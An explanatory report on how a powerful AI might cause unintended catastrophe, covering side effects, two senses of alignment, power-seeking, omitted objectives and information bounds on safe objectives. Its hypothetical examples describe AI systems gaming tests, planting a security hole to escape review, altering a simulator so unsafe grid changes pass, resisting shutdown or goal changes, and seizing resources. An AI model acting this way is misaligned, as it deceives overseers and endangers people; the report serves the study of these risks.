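# Unintended catastrophe from a powerful AI pursuing a goal

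## What a side effect is and what alignment means

An unintended catastrophe is a very large harm that nobody wanted and that a powerful AI causes while pursuing some other goal. In one thought experiment, a machine assigned to prove a theorem turns the planet into computing equipment to get the proof. In another, an AI studying new physics runs an experiment that triggers a process it did not foresee. Nobody in these stories intends harm, unlike in misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI to harm others.

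Many researchers see alignment as protection against such accidents. Alignment is, roughly, the work of making an AI's goals match people's goals. How much protection it gives depends on what caused the accident and on what "alignment" means, since researchers use the word in at least two ways.

### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a small example of how side effects arise. A cleaning robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

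The broken vase is a side effect, a change an agent makes to the world that is not part of the goal its designers gave it. An agent is any system that chooses actions. Side effects can be harmless or even welcome, but Amodei and colleagues expect them to be bad on average because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, and a random change is more likely to harm that arrangement than improve it.

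Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering the box and loses 0.01 points for every second it takes. The straight route takes 5 seconds and breaks the vase, for a score of 0.95. The route around the vase takes 7 seconds and scores 0.93, so the robot goes straight. Leaving something out of an objective has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, as if it were worthless. The robot will therefore break the vase for any gain in score, here 0.02 points, even if its designers care about the vase a great deal.

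The designers could subtract 0.03 points for a broken vase, and this robot would take the longer route. But it could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every possible disruption and set a penalty for each. A designer who says "move the box" usually means something closer to "move the box, within the limits of common sense about everything else", and the second half is very hard to write down. Technical remedies such as an impact penalty, which lowers an agent's score for changing the world beyond what its task needs, are meant to work without such a list.

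*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately uses office robots as examples. It argues that discussion of extreme scenarios often becomes speculative and imprecise, and that the same difficulty already exists in ordinary machine learning. It expects the difficulty to grow as agents work in more complex environments and directly control things such as industrial processes, because people cannot always step in to correct them. An equally indifferent agent that controls much more than a robot confined to one room can do far more damage.

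### Objectives and world models

The explainer *What is AI alignment?* describes a simplified AI with two separate parts, one holding what it wants and the other holding the facts it believes. For each action open to it, the AI predicts what would happen, judges how good that would be, and then takes the action with the best expected result. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that makes this sum largest:

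Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here *s* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability the AI gives to *s* if it does *a*, and U(*s*) is the score it gives to *s*.

The probabilities come from the AI's world model, its picture of how the world works, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. The scores are its objective, meaning whatever its choices actually optimise, which can differ from what its training rewarded. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) illustrates this with evolution, which optimised humans for reproductive fitness without giving them the aim of maximising it. Real AI systems are less tidy than the formula, and engineers usually cannot point to one part of a neural network that holds the objective and another that holds the world model. Separating the two still helps in working out what went wrong.

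A proxy objective only approximates what the designers want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that writes software. Its developers reward it according to how many of its pull requests (proposed changes to a program) go into use. They want good code, which tends to get accepted, so the proxy works for a while. But the AI learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. It writes mediocre tests that its code will easily pass and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Once the developers trust it and relax their oversight, it has more ways to get changes through, including planting a security hole that later lets it deploy code without review.

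A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds that it would be able to act in the physical world but would still be limited by physics, biology, economics and computational complexity. It would therefore have a better world model than any person, but it could still be wrong, most obviously about things that nobody has tried.

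### Two senses of "aligned"

Christiano defines an AI as aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property intent alignment and described the stereotypical failure as an AI that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing.

The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a bad side effect because they do not know everything about the world, or foresee it without realising that their employer would mind. They are still aligned, and teaching them more would make them a better assistant without making them more aligned. In another of Christiano's examples, an assistant goes to buy apples because they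 believe their employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant counts as aligned because they were trying to get what the employer wanted and were only mistaken about what that was.

In *AI alignment*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the subject much more broadly, as how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". On this reading, an aligned AI must also achieve good outcomes, so the alignment problem remains unsolved if an AI means well but wrecks the planet.

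The sentence "an aligned AI could destroy the world by accident" describes a real possibility if "aligned" is used in Christiano's sense, but is nearly a contradiction in the stronger sense. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a machine, including its motives, its knowledge and the odds of disaster, and still give opposite answers about whether alignment would make it safe. Much of the argument about how much alignment matters is of this kind.

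Christiano prefers the narrow usage because the broad one includes many problems that seem less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. If alignment covers everything a good outcome depends on, then a physicist who works out whether a certain kind of particle collision is dangerous is doing alignment research, since an AI might need the answer. The argument for the broad usage is that an AI's good intentions don't help the people killed in an accident it causes, and a field that studies only intentions could lose sight of that.

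The narrow sense of alignment also leaves some cases unclear. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator prefers them to oranges is still trying to do what the operator wants. It is less clear whether to call an AI aligned if it is wrong about nearly everything its operator wants. Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise", and that neither "trying" nor "what H wants" (H is the operator) has a settled meaning when applied to an AI.

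The narrow sense of alignment is still more useful for judging accidents because it leaves open whether alignment would have helped, whereas in the strong sense it would have helped by definition. "Aligned" without qualification therefore means here that an AI is trying to do what the people it serves want, whether or not it knows enough to succeed.

Literal obedience does not meet even the narrow standard. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, responds to the defence that the AI was only doing what it was told by pointing out that the same is true of the paperclip maximiser. This imaginary AI is ordered to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the whole world into them. The person who gave the order wanted paperclips but also to go on living, and an AI that was trying to do what that person wanted would have taken both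 into account.

### Three ways to break a vase

The formula for choosing an action can contain an error in either the objective or the world model. Harm can also occur when both are correct. The vase can break in any of these three ways, and someone who finds the pieces could not tell which.

- **The objective is wrong.** The robot sees the vase, predicts correctly that it will break, and gives that no weight. An everyday case is a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, and finds that they hang up on customers with difficult problems.
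- **The objective is right but the world model is wrong.** The robot's scoring puts a proper price on the vase, but its camera is dirty and it takes the path to be clear. People do the same when they cook a meal with peanuts for a guest whose allergy they know nothing about.
- **Both are right, and the agent knowingly accepts a small risk.** Suppose a broken vase costs 5 points and the robot correctly puts the chance of clipping it on the straight route at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is 0.005 points and the detour costs 0.02, so the robot goes straight, and once in a long while the vase breaks. A surgeon who recommends a worthwhile operation, knowing that a few patients die under anaesthetic, reasons in this way.

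The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. If the vase's owner would have gone around it even when the odds of breaking it were 1 in 1,000, then the robot's objective understates how much the owner dislikes the risk, and the gamble is a case of a wrong objective. Ignorance about people's wishes is also hard to classify. Amodei and colleagues want their robot to throw away stray candy wrappers and put aside stray cellphones, but its designers cannot check every decision, and sometimes it will guess wrong about what belongs to somebody. If the robot has a fixed list of rewards, a wrong guess looks like a fault in the objective, but if its objective is to do what its operators want, a wrong guess about their wishes is a fault in the world model, because those wishes are facts about the world.

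Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction in different terms. They call it misalignment when an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the AI does not know that harm will follow. In their usage, "know" covers anything present in the system or in the process that trained it, including a faulty reward. The robot that ignores the vase is therefore misaligned, even though it has no desire to break the vase. An AI makes a mistake if it tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, when nobody has told it about the funeral. It also makes a mistake if it designs a new compound on request and the compound turns out to have destructive properties that nothing the AI knew suggested. For the compound example, the paper refers to ice-nine, a fictional material from a Kurt Vonnegut novel.

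Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm. There are few situations where a handful of actions could do enormous damage without an adversary involved, and ordinary safety engineering, such as testing new systems and introducing them gradually, has kept severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. They allow for two exceptions: military use, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite the stakes, and scientific research that leads to a dangerous technology. They suggest that if scientists had not already warned about mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules), an AI might have developed it without understanding the danger.

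The second exception covers much of this report's subject, since an AI exploring unknown physics is doing that sort of research. The paper also concentrates on AI at about the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work. Its reassurance is fairly convincing for an AI that runs a power grid, where engineers know roughly what can go wrong, but less so for one doing things that have no safety record.

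### Questions to ask of a case

Given a particular disaster, real or imagined, three questions help to place it.

Amodei and colleagues call an objective wrong if maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The test is whether the agent would still have done the harm if it had known everything. The robot that gives the vase no weight would still break it, so its objective is at fault. The robot with the dirty camera would not break it, and neither would the gambling robot, because it would know beforehand whether this was the unlucky trip.

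Whether the agent could have foreseen the harm depends on what it already knew and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. For example, a robot can wipe a dirty lens to see better. The designer of a new compound can make a tiny amount first and see what it does, although with something like ice-nine, even a tiny amount might cause the disaster.

*Would better alignment have prevented it?* To answer this, we keep the agent's knowledge the same and change only its motives, so that it tries to do what its operators want. The robot that ignored the vase would now go round it. The gambling robot would go round only if its owner is more cautious than its old scoring allowed for. The robot with the dirty camera is harder to judge. Christiano expects an aligned AI to decide when to stop and ask by weighing how much the matter is likely to mean to the operator, how sure it is of its own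 guess and how annoying the question would be. Better alignment might therefore save the vase if the robot notices that its picture is blurred, because it would have a reason to slow down or call someone over. It would have no reason to ask if it didn't suspect that anything was in its way.

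## A machine told to prove a theorem

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, imagined a machine that destroys the world while doing mathematics. Someone asks it to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved. More computers would improve its chances, so it turns the Earth into computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded the story in *Superintelligence* (2014). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) retells Bostrom's version, in which the AI converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Bostrom's AI also uses the atoms of the people who wanted the answer.

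The points where the zeta function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros relevant to this distribution lie on one vertical line. It suits the thought experiment because asking an AI to prove it sounds harmless. A proof is only a text, and a designer worried about dangerous uses of AI would probably not think of pure mathematics.

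### From a data centre to a planet

Suppose the machine's objective scores 1 if it proves the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is then its probability of success, and it takes whichever action makes that probability highest.

Suppose also that it starts with a data centre that draws 1 gigawatt, that this gives it a 90% chance of success, and that each doubling of its computing power halves the chance of failure. The first doubling raises its chance of success to 95% and the second to 97.5%. The tenth adds about a hundredth of a percentage point, and the twenty-first adds about 1 in 20 million. That is still an increase, so the machine goes ahead. By then it is drawing about 2 million gigawatts, roughly a hundred times as much power as all of humanity uses.

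People need that energy, and the land and metal that go with it, but the objective leaves out their needs, the same kind of omission that led to the broken vase. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) uses Minsky's story to make this point. The machine may correctly predict that people would disapprove, but letting them keep resources for other purposes would lower its chance of finding a proof. Turner attributes this behavior to a powerful search for the plan with the best score, not to "ill will".

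A small penalty for using resources would still let the machine use a great deal. If each doubling of its resources lowered the machine's score by a millionth of a point, it would stop after the sixteenth doubling, when it was using about three times the world's present energy supply. The designers have to get the size of the penalty roughly right. Turner's thesis proposes a more general penalty for changing the world.

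These numbers are invented, and real returns could fall faster. If extra computing stopped helping at some point, the machine would have no reason to acquire more. Taking resources is also risky for the machine, because people would fight back and might switch it off before it finds a proof. A weak machine therefore has good reason to stay inside its data centre, even if it cares about nobody. The story requires a machine that expects to win, which in practice means a superintelligence or something close to one.

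### Instrumental goals

The machine in Minsky's story acquires computers as an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps with the goal it was given. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal leads to the same few instrumental ones. Omohundro's example is a robot built to play chess. The robot can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would win more games with better hardware, so it has a reason to acquire some, perhaps by breaking into other machines. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since a future version that cared about something else would play less chess. Omohundro expected these tendencies to appear unless designers specifically counteracted them.

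Turner gave the argument a mathematical form. In a simplified case, an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the ten states are given random rewards, each is equally likely to have the highest, so nine out of ten objectives favour staying on. Turner proved more general results for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves step by step between states and collects rewards. In a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and its options open. Turner then extended the result to agents that do not choose optimally, and showed that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows as more power is at stake.

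"Most" here means most of the objectives that are mathematically possible. Developers do not pick objectives at random, so the theorems cannot give the probability that a particular trained system will seek power. They do count against the idea that the problem is peculiar to goals such as proving theorems or making paperclips. Turner also describes how training could produce the problem without anyone choosing a bad objective. If staying alive and gathering resources helped agents score well during training, the agents might come to value those things for their own sake.

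### Goals with an end

Bostrom argues that a machine told to prove one theorem might not stop once it had a proof, even though its goal seems more modest than making as many paperclips as possible. *Superintelligence* gives the example of an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them and counts them, but a sensible reasoner is never completely certain of anything, and the AI might have miscounted or its memory might be faulty. Since nothing else has any value to it, it would do best to use the rest of the planet to count the paperclips again with better instruments.

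Once the theorem prover has a proof, its expected score is the probability that the proof is correct. Checking the proof on a second computer, built to a different design, raises that probability slightly, and checking it on a third raises it slightly more. The arithmetic is the same as before, with the chance of an undetected error in place of the chance of failure.

The designers could ask for less by having the machine accept any plan that gives a 95% chance of success. Running a program on the existing computers might then be enough, but so would seizing the planet, and both plans would meet the objective equally well. Bostrom objects that nothing guarantees the machine would choose the smaller plan. In practice, a machine that takes the first adequate plan it finds would probably find a small one, because small plans are usually simpler. Asking for less therefore seems to reduce the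 danger a good deal without removing it. The machine might still build a second machine to do the work without setting the same 95% threshold for it.

### How much computing would heat the Earth

A machine that kept adding computers would become dangerous long before it had used up the planet, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they consume into heat.

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and radiates the same amount back into space. Its average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature. If the atmosphere goes on letting the same share of the surface's heat escape, the planet at temperature *T* radiates

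240 × (*T* / 288)⁴ watts per square metre.

At 289 kelvin this comes to 243.35 watts, so an extra 3.35 watts per square metre would hold the planet one degree warmer. The Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so the total is 1,700 terawatts (a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts). The same steps for 298 kelvin give the figure for ten degrees. The comparisons assume that the world now uses about 20 terawatts and that one of the largest AI data centres draws about 1 gigawatt.

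| Warming | Extra heat per square metre | Total power | Multiple of world energy use | Equivalent in 1-gigawatt data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 3.35 watts | 1,700 terawatts | 85 | 1.7 million |
| 10 °C | 35 watts | 18,000 terawatts | 900 | 18 million |

The imaginary theorem prover exceeds the power in the first row at its twenty-first doubling and the power in the second at its twenty-fifth. At a trillion operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of good AI chips in the mid-2020s, the first row corresponds to about 2 × 10²⁷ operations per second. More efficient chips would not spare the planet, because a machine that always seeks more computing would use the saved energy to compute more.

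By this formula, the waste heat from all human energy use today warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree. Data centres of every kind drew about 50 gigawatts on average in 2024, and that figure would have to double fifteen times to reach 1,700 terawatts.

The calculation leaves out several feedbacks, most of which increase the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground or sea that absorbs more sunlight. Clouds change too, but their effect is harder to predict. Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling carbon dioxide, which adds a little under 4 watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. At that rate, one degree of warming would take only about 650 terawatts. The oceans would delay the full warming by decades or longer.

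The amount of warming also depends on the source of the power. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so they add heat only where they are darker than what they cover. The figures in the table apply to nuclear power, or to sunlight that the machine collects in space and sends down. Fossil fuels would do most of their damage through carbon dioxide.

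### The frozen planet

In an interview with the podcast Triggernometry (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested the opposite outcome, in which an AI might cool the whole planet because computers work more efficiently in the cold, and everyone would die as a result. The least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is a constant and *T* is the absolute temperature, so halving the temperature halves the minimum. Present chips use far more than this minimum, and an AI would have to weigh the gain against the difficulty of cooling a planet, perhaps by blocking sunlight.

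Yampolskiy told the interviewers that such examples were "hypotheticals which are not grounded in anything". The point was that an AI with no built-in concern for people would not treat their deaths as an obstacle.

The theory allows the planet to be either boiled or frozen, so a sceptic could fairly say that it does not predict much about what a superintelligence would do. But the argument depends only on the objective giving no weight to the temperature people need. Engineering details then determine whether the machine would heat or cool the planet, and most temperatures that suit a computer would not suit us.

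Better alignment would prevent both disasters. The theorem prover would do the same even with perfect knowledge, so the fault is in its objective. If it were trying to do what its operators wanted, it would stop adding computers well before the oceans warmed, and stop checking the proof about when a mathematician would.

### The proof of November 2026

People have now asked an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the hypothesis is proved. The first attempt failed. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described it in August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of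 small programs.

The effort produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. It raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but did not prove the hypothesis. Sumner mostly contributed messages such as "keep going", which seem to have helped Claude get past its doubt that it could make progress.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his account. Alpöge writes that he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding real one, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November with a proof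 of a more general form of the hypothesis. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, notes that this proof, unlike other recent results from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no version for human readers, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

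Alpöge has not said how much computing the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) criticises this omission, because the figure would show what a person without a large company's computers could hope to do. Even if the work had occupied an entire 1-gigawatt data centre for the whole six weeks of the timeline, it would have drawn less than a millionth of the power needed to warm the Earth by one degree.

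So the problem did not need a planet's worth of computers, and any version of the story in which only a planet-sized machine could find the proof is wrong. This does not affect the main argument, in which the machine keeps expanding because some doubt always remains, however easy the problem is.

The way people checked the proof shows how they differ from Bostrom's agent. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that dozens of people compiled the code within about a day, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers came with formal proofs that they could not accept a false proof, provided the usual axioms of set theory are sound. The volunteers declared "full confidence" and stopped checking.

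A machine that valued only the truth of the theorem could have continued, building new computers to rule out a problem with set theory or a hardware fault common to all the existing ones. The volunteers stopped because they had other uses for their time and their computers.

None of this tests an open-ended maximiser, because Claude does not appear to be one. A machine that cared only about the proof would not have needed Sumner's encouragement. It would have asked for more computers or looked for a way to get them, and Anthropic's account gives no sign that Claude did either. This is some evidence about Claude's motives, but weaker evidence about what a much more powerful system would do, because Claude could not have taken over the planet even if it had wanted to, and a maximiser in the same position might also have behaved well.

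### Whether understanding the request is enough

Turner argues that a machine clever enough to take over the Earth might realise that nobody wanted it to and carry on regardless. Many people find Minsky's story unconvincing because they think such a machine would surely realise this. Turner's point seems decisive against the argument that intelligence alone would keep us safe.

The objection is stronger for current AI systems. Nobody gives Claude a one-line objective the way Minsky's designers did. It learns from an enormous amount of human writing and from further training, and it usually understands the unstated part of a request and acts on it. Taken literally, "take a real stab" sets no limit on effort or resources. Claude read the phrase roughly as a colleague would. When it had a result, it offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

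Proof checkers offer another small test. An AI that cared only about getting its proof accepted could look for a bug in the checker, which might be easier than proving the theorem. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, but that he had not seen an agent try to exploit one in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

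Yampolskiy draws a gloomier conclusion from the same fact about training. Developers do not write these systems line by line, so they cannot write in a rule that protects people. They can only train a system and then study how it behaves. Good behaviour in familiar situations may not carry over to a system with far more power than any its developers could test.

The success in mathematics may make this problem harder. A computer can mark a proof right or wrong without human judgement, so mathematics suits training by trial and error. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks they may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If Yudkowsky is right, developers will have a strong incentive to train AI on whatever a computer can score. A system trained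 mainly that way would be less likely to learn the unstated part of a request, and could end up closer to Minsky's machine than Claude was in August.

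## Repairing the oceans with an incomplete objective

An AI could also cause a catastrophe while doing something that nearly everyone wants done. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans. Seawater absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and becomes more acidic, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells. The AI invents a catalyst that greatly speeds up a reaction between the sea and the air, and the reaction returns the water to its old acidity. It also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

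Losing a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen probably wouldn't suffocate people at sea level. They would still get slightly more oxygen with each breath than people in Bogotá, at 2,600 metres, do today. But the AI would have no reason to stop at a quarter. Its objective depends on the acidity of the water and gives no weight to oxygen, so the AI would use half the atmosphere's oxygen if the last small improvement in acidity required it.

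Minsky's theorem prover ruins the planet by gathering computers, while the ocean AI gathers nothing and does harm through the method it picks. The objective is at fault in both stories. Even perfect knowledge of chemistry would not change the ocean AI's choice, but an AI with the same knowledge that was trying to do what people wanted would look for another method, or at least ask first.

The obvious repair is to add oxygen to the objective. The AI would then look for the best method that spares oxygen, which might poison the plankton or darken the sky. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell compares the problem to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third wish is always to undo the first two. In Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan describes a company that tells a machine to sell more fertility treatment. The machine encourages people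 to put off having children, because more of them will then need treatment.

### Two goods and one budget

Leaving something out of an objective is often harmless. A chess program's objective leaves out the oceans, for example, and the program does nothing to them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an omission causes harm.

In the model, people care about *L* features of the world and want more of each. The features compete for limited resources, so only some combinations are possible. A robot has a proxy objective that includes only *J* of the *L* features, and it keeps changing the world to raise its score.

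The smallest case has two features, and the proxy mentions one of them. Suppose that a healthy sea and breathable air draw on a single budget of 100 units. The sea gets *x* units, the air gets *y*, and people's overall satisfaction is

U = log₂ *x* + log₂ *y*.

Doubling either good adds one point, so an extra unit adds the most when the good is scarce. The AI's proxy includes only the sea term, log₂ *x*.

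| Units for the sea | Units for the air | Proxy score | People's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.32 | 9.81 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.64 | 11.29 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.49 | 9.81 |
| 99 | 1 | 6.63 | 6.63 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.00 |

The AI does good at first because the sea was short of resources, but after the halfway point it does harm. Between the last two rows, people lose more than 6 points and the AI gains about a hundredth of a point, which still gives it a reason to continue.

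Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general version in a few lines. Suppose the robot settled on a final state in which some omitted feature was above its minimum. It could lower that feature slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature it does score, and get a higher score, so the state could not have been final.

The minimum value of an omitted feature might be tolerable. If a law of nature reserved 10 units for the air, the AI would have to stop at the third row, where people are exactly as well off as they were at the start. People can end up arbitrarily badly off only if an omitted feature can fall far enough.

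Their theorem also requires that no amount of one good can make up for unlimited losses of the others. Formally, for every level *u*, the set of possible states with U at or above *u* must be compact, which here means roughly that it does not extend to infinity in any direction. Changing the state far enough in any direction therefore makes it either impossible or undesirable. This condition is both necessary and sufficient. It usually holds when people value each extra unit of a good less than the one before, or when each extra unit takes more resources to provide.

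Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends posts on a social network. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they have the system optimise revenue and engagement. Overall value rises for a while and then falls below its starting level. This happens whichever two of the four features the designers choose.

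The assumption that everything competes for the same resources fits an AI that can rework a planet, but not a chess program, which cannot reach the oceans' resources. Some things that people value, such as a language or a friendship, use hardly anything that an AI would want. The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues indefinitely, and a robot that stopped at the second row of the table would have done only good.

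### How much information a safe objective needs

A designer might respond by trying to include everything that matters in the objective. Nobody could list it all by hand, but an AI might learn it from a large enough collection of human judgements. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) concludes that this would take far more information than anyone could supply.

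Their model has a true reward, *r\**(*o*), which measures how good an outcome *o* is for the designer, on a scale from −1 to 1. The AI does not know the true reward, so it maximises a proxy reward, *r̂*(*o*). Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the AI brought it about. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist.

The AI chooses a policy, a complete plan for how to act in every situation. It is assumed to understand its environment thoroughly enough to know the probability that each policy leads to each outcome. It picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. V̂ is the expected true reward of that policy, averaged over all the environments and preferences the designer might turn out to have.

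They compare V̂ with two baselines:

- **The contemporary value, V₀,** is the best expected true reward that a policy can earn without using any information about the environment or about what people want. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network is an example. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world much as it was.
- **The primordial value, V̄,** is the best expected true reward from optimising a goal that contains no information about what people want. Here the robot is superintelligent and understands the world perfectly, but its goal is arbitrary. It might rearrange everything into a state that means nothing to anybody.

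Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where V₀ is well above zero and V̄ is close to zero. They place a safety threshold, V†, between the two, no lower than V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the arbitrary-goal case. Performance below V† counts as catastrophic. The threshold may be as high as V₀, in which case any AI that does worse on average than an idle one counts as catastrophic. The term fits its ordinary meaning only when V† is far below the value of the world people have now.

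Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain for the AI to stay above the threshold. If V̂ ≥ V†, then

I(*r\**; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, or how many bits the proxy carries about what people want. A designer who sends the AI a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. On the right, *p* measures how attainable outcomes are. For any one outcome, consider the chance that a fully informed AI could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The largest such chance is *p*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

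D(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

It grows as *b* approaches zero, so the requirement is heavier when arbitrary goals lead to worse results.

The theorem has three independence conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution. What people want must be unrelated to what is attainable. Once the true reward is fixed, the proxy must also be independent of the environment, so the designer cannot tailor the proxy to the world the AI will act in.

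An example with 1,000 boxes shows why the bound contains 1/*p*. Each box holds a huge number of outcomes, and one in 1,024 of them is safe. The designer scores all the outcomes in advance. Then one box opens at random, and the AI brings about the highest-scoring outcome in it. Ensuring that a safe outcome scores highest in one box takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The designer does not know which box will open, so they must do this for all 1,000, which takes 10,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues describe the scores as a contingency plan. If the highest-scoring outcome is unattainable, the next must be safe too, and so on down to the first one the AI can reach.

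The bound depends heavily on the numbers used. Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is one in a million and *p* is one in a billion. D is then about 9 bits, and the designer has to supply 9 billion bits, or a little over a gigabyte. Developers train large language models on tens of terabytes of text, much of it about what people like and dislike, so they could easily supply a gigabyte. The theorem gives only a minimum, though, so supplying that much would not guarantee safety.

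### The coding agent and the energy grid

Marklund and colleagues apply the model to an AI that writes and maintains the software for an energy grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people manage it now. An AI that did nothing would preserve that value, and one that acted at random would probably cause minor disruptions at worst, because even writing a change that reviewers will accept takes some skill.

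Suppose the AI is superintelligent and its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, in which a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and the system cuts the power before anything breaks. The AI loosens the thresholds, so the number of outages falls. The simulator might reveal the danger, so the AI changes the simulator too. The software still passes the tests while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

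Suppose, for illustration, that the grid has 100 outages a year, 90 of them protective shutdowns in response to overloads, and the AI eliminates all 90. If each of those overloads now has a 1% chance of bringing down the whole grid, the chance of at least one collapse in a year is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. There is about a 40% chance that the year passes without a collapse, in which case the operators would see only 10 outages, their best record ever.

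Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist quoted in Prospect, objects that such disasters require people to be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control without testing it. The grid's operators do test their AI, but it can alter the test. They could fix this by keeping the simulator out of the AI's reach. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have found it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to find and exclude in advance.

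They estimate that the information needed for the grid is far more than a gigabyte. An outcome in this example is the entire sequence of requests, data and logs that the AI will ever receive, and specifying one might take terabytes. Any one sequence is very unlikely to be attainable, so the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them, and no designer could provide a billion terabytes.

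This estimate seems too high, because picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it. If one outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough to pick one out, however long its full description is. The terabytes are necessary only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. That may be true of all conceivable sequences of sensor readings, most of which are gibberish, but it is much less obviously true of what an AI could actually do to a grid.

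### The right amount of capability

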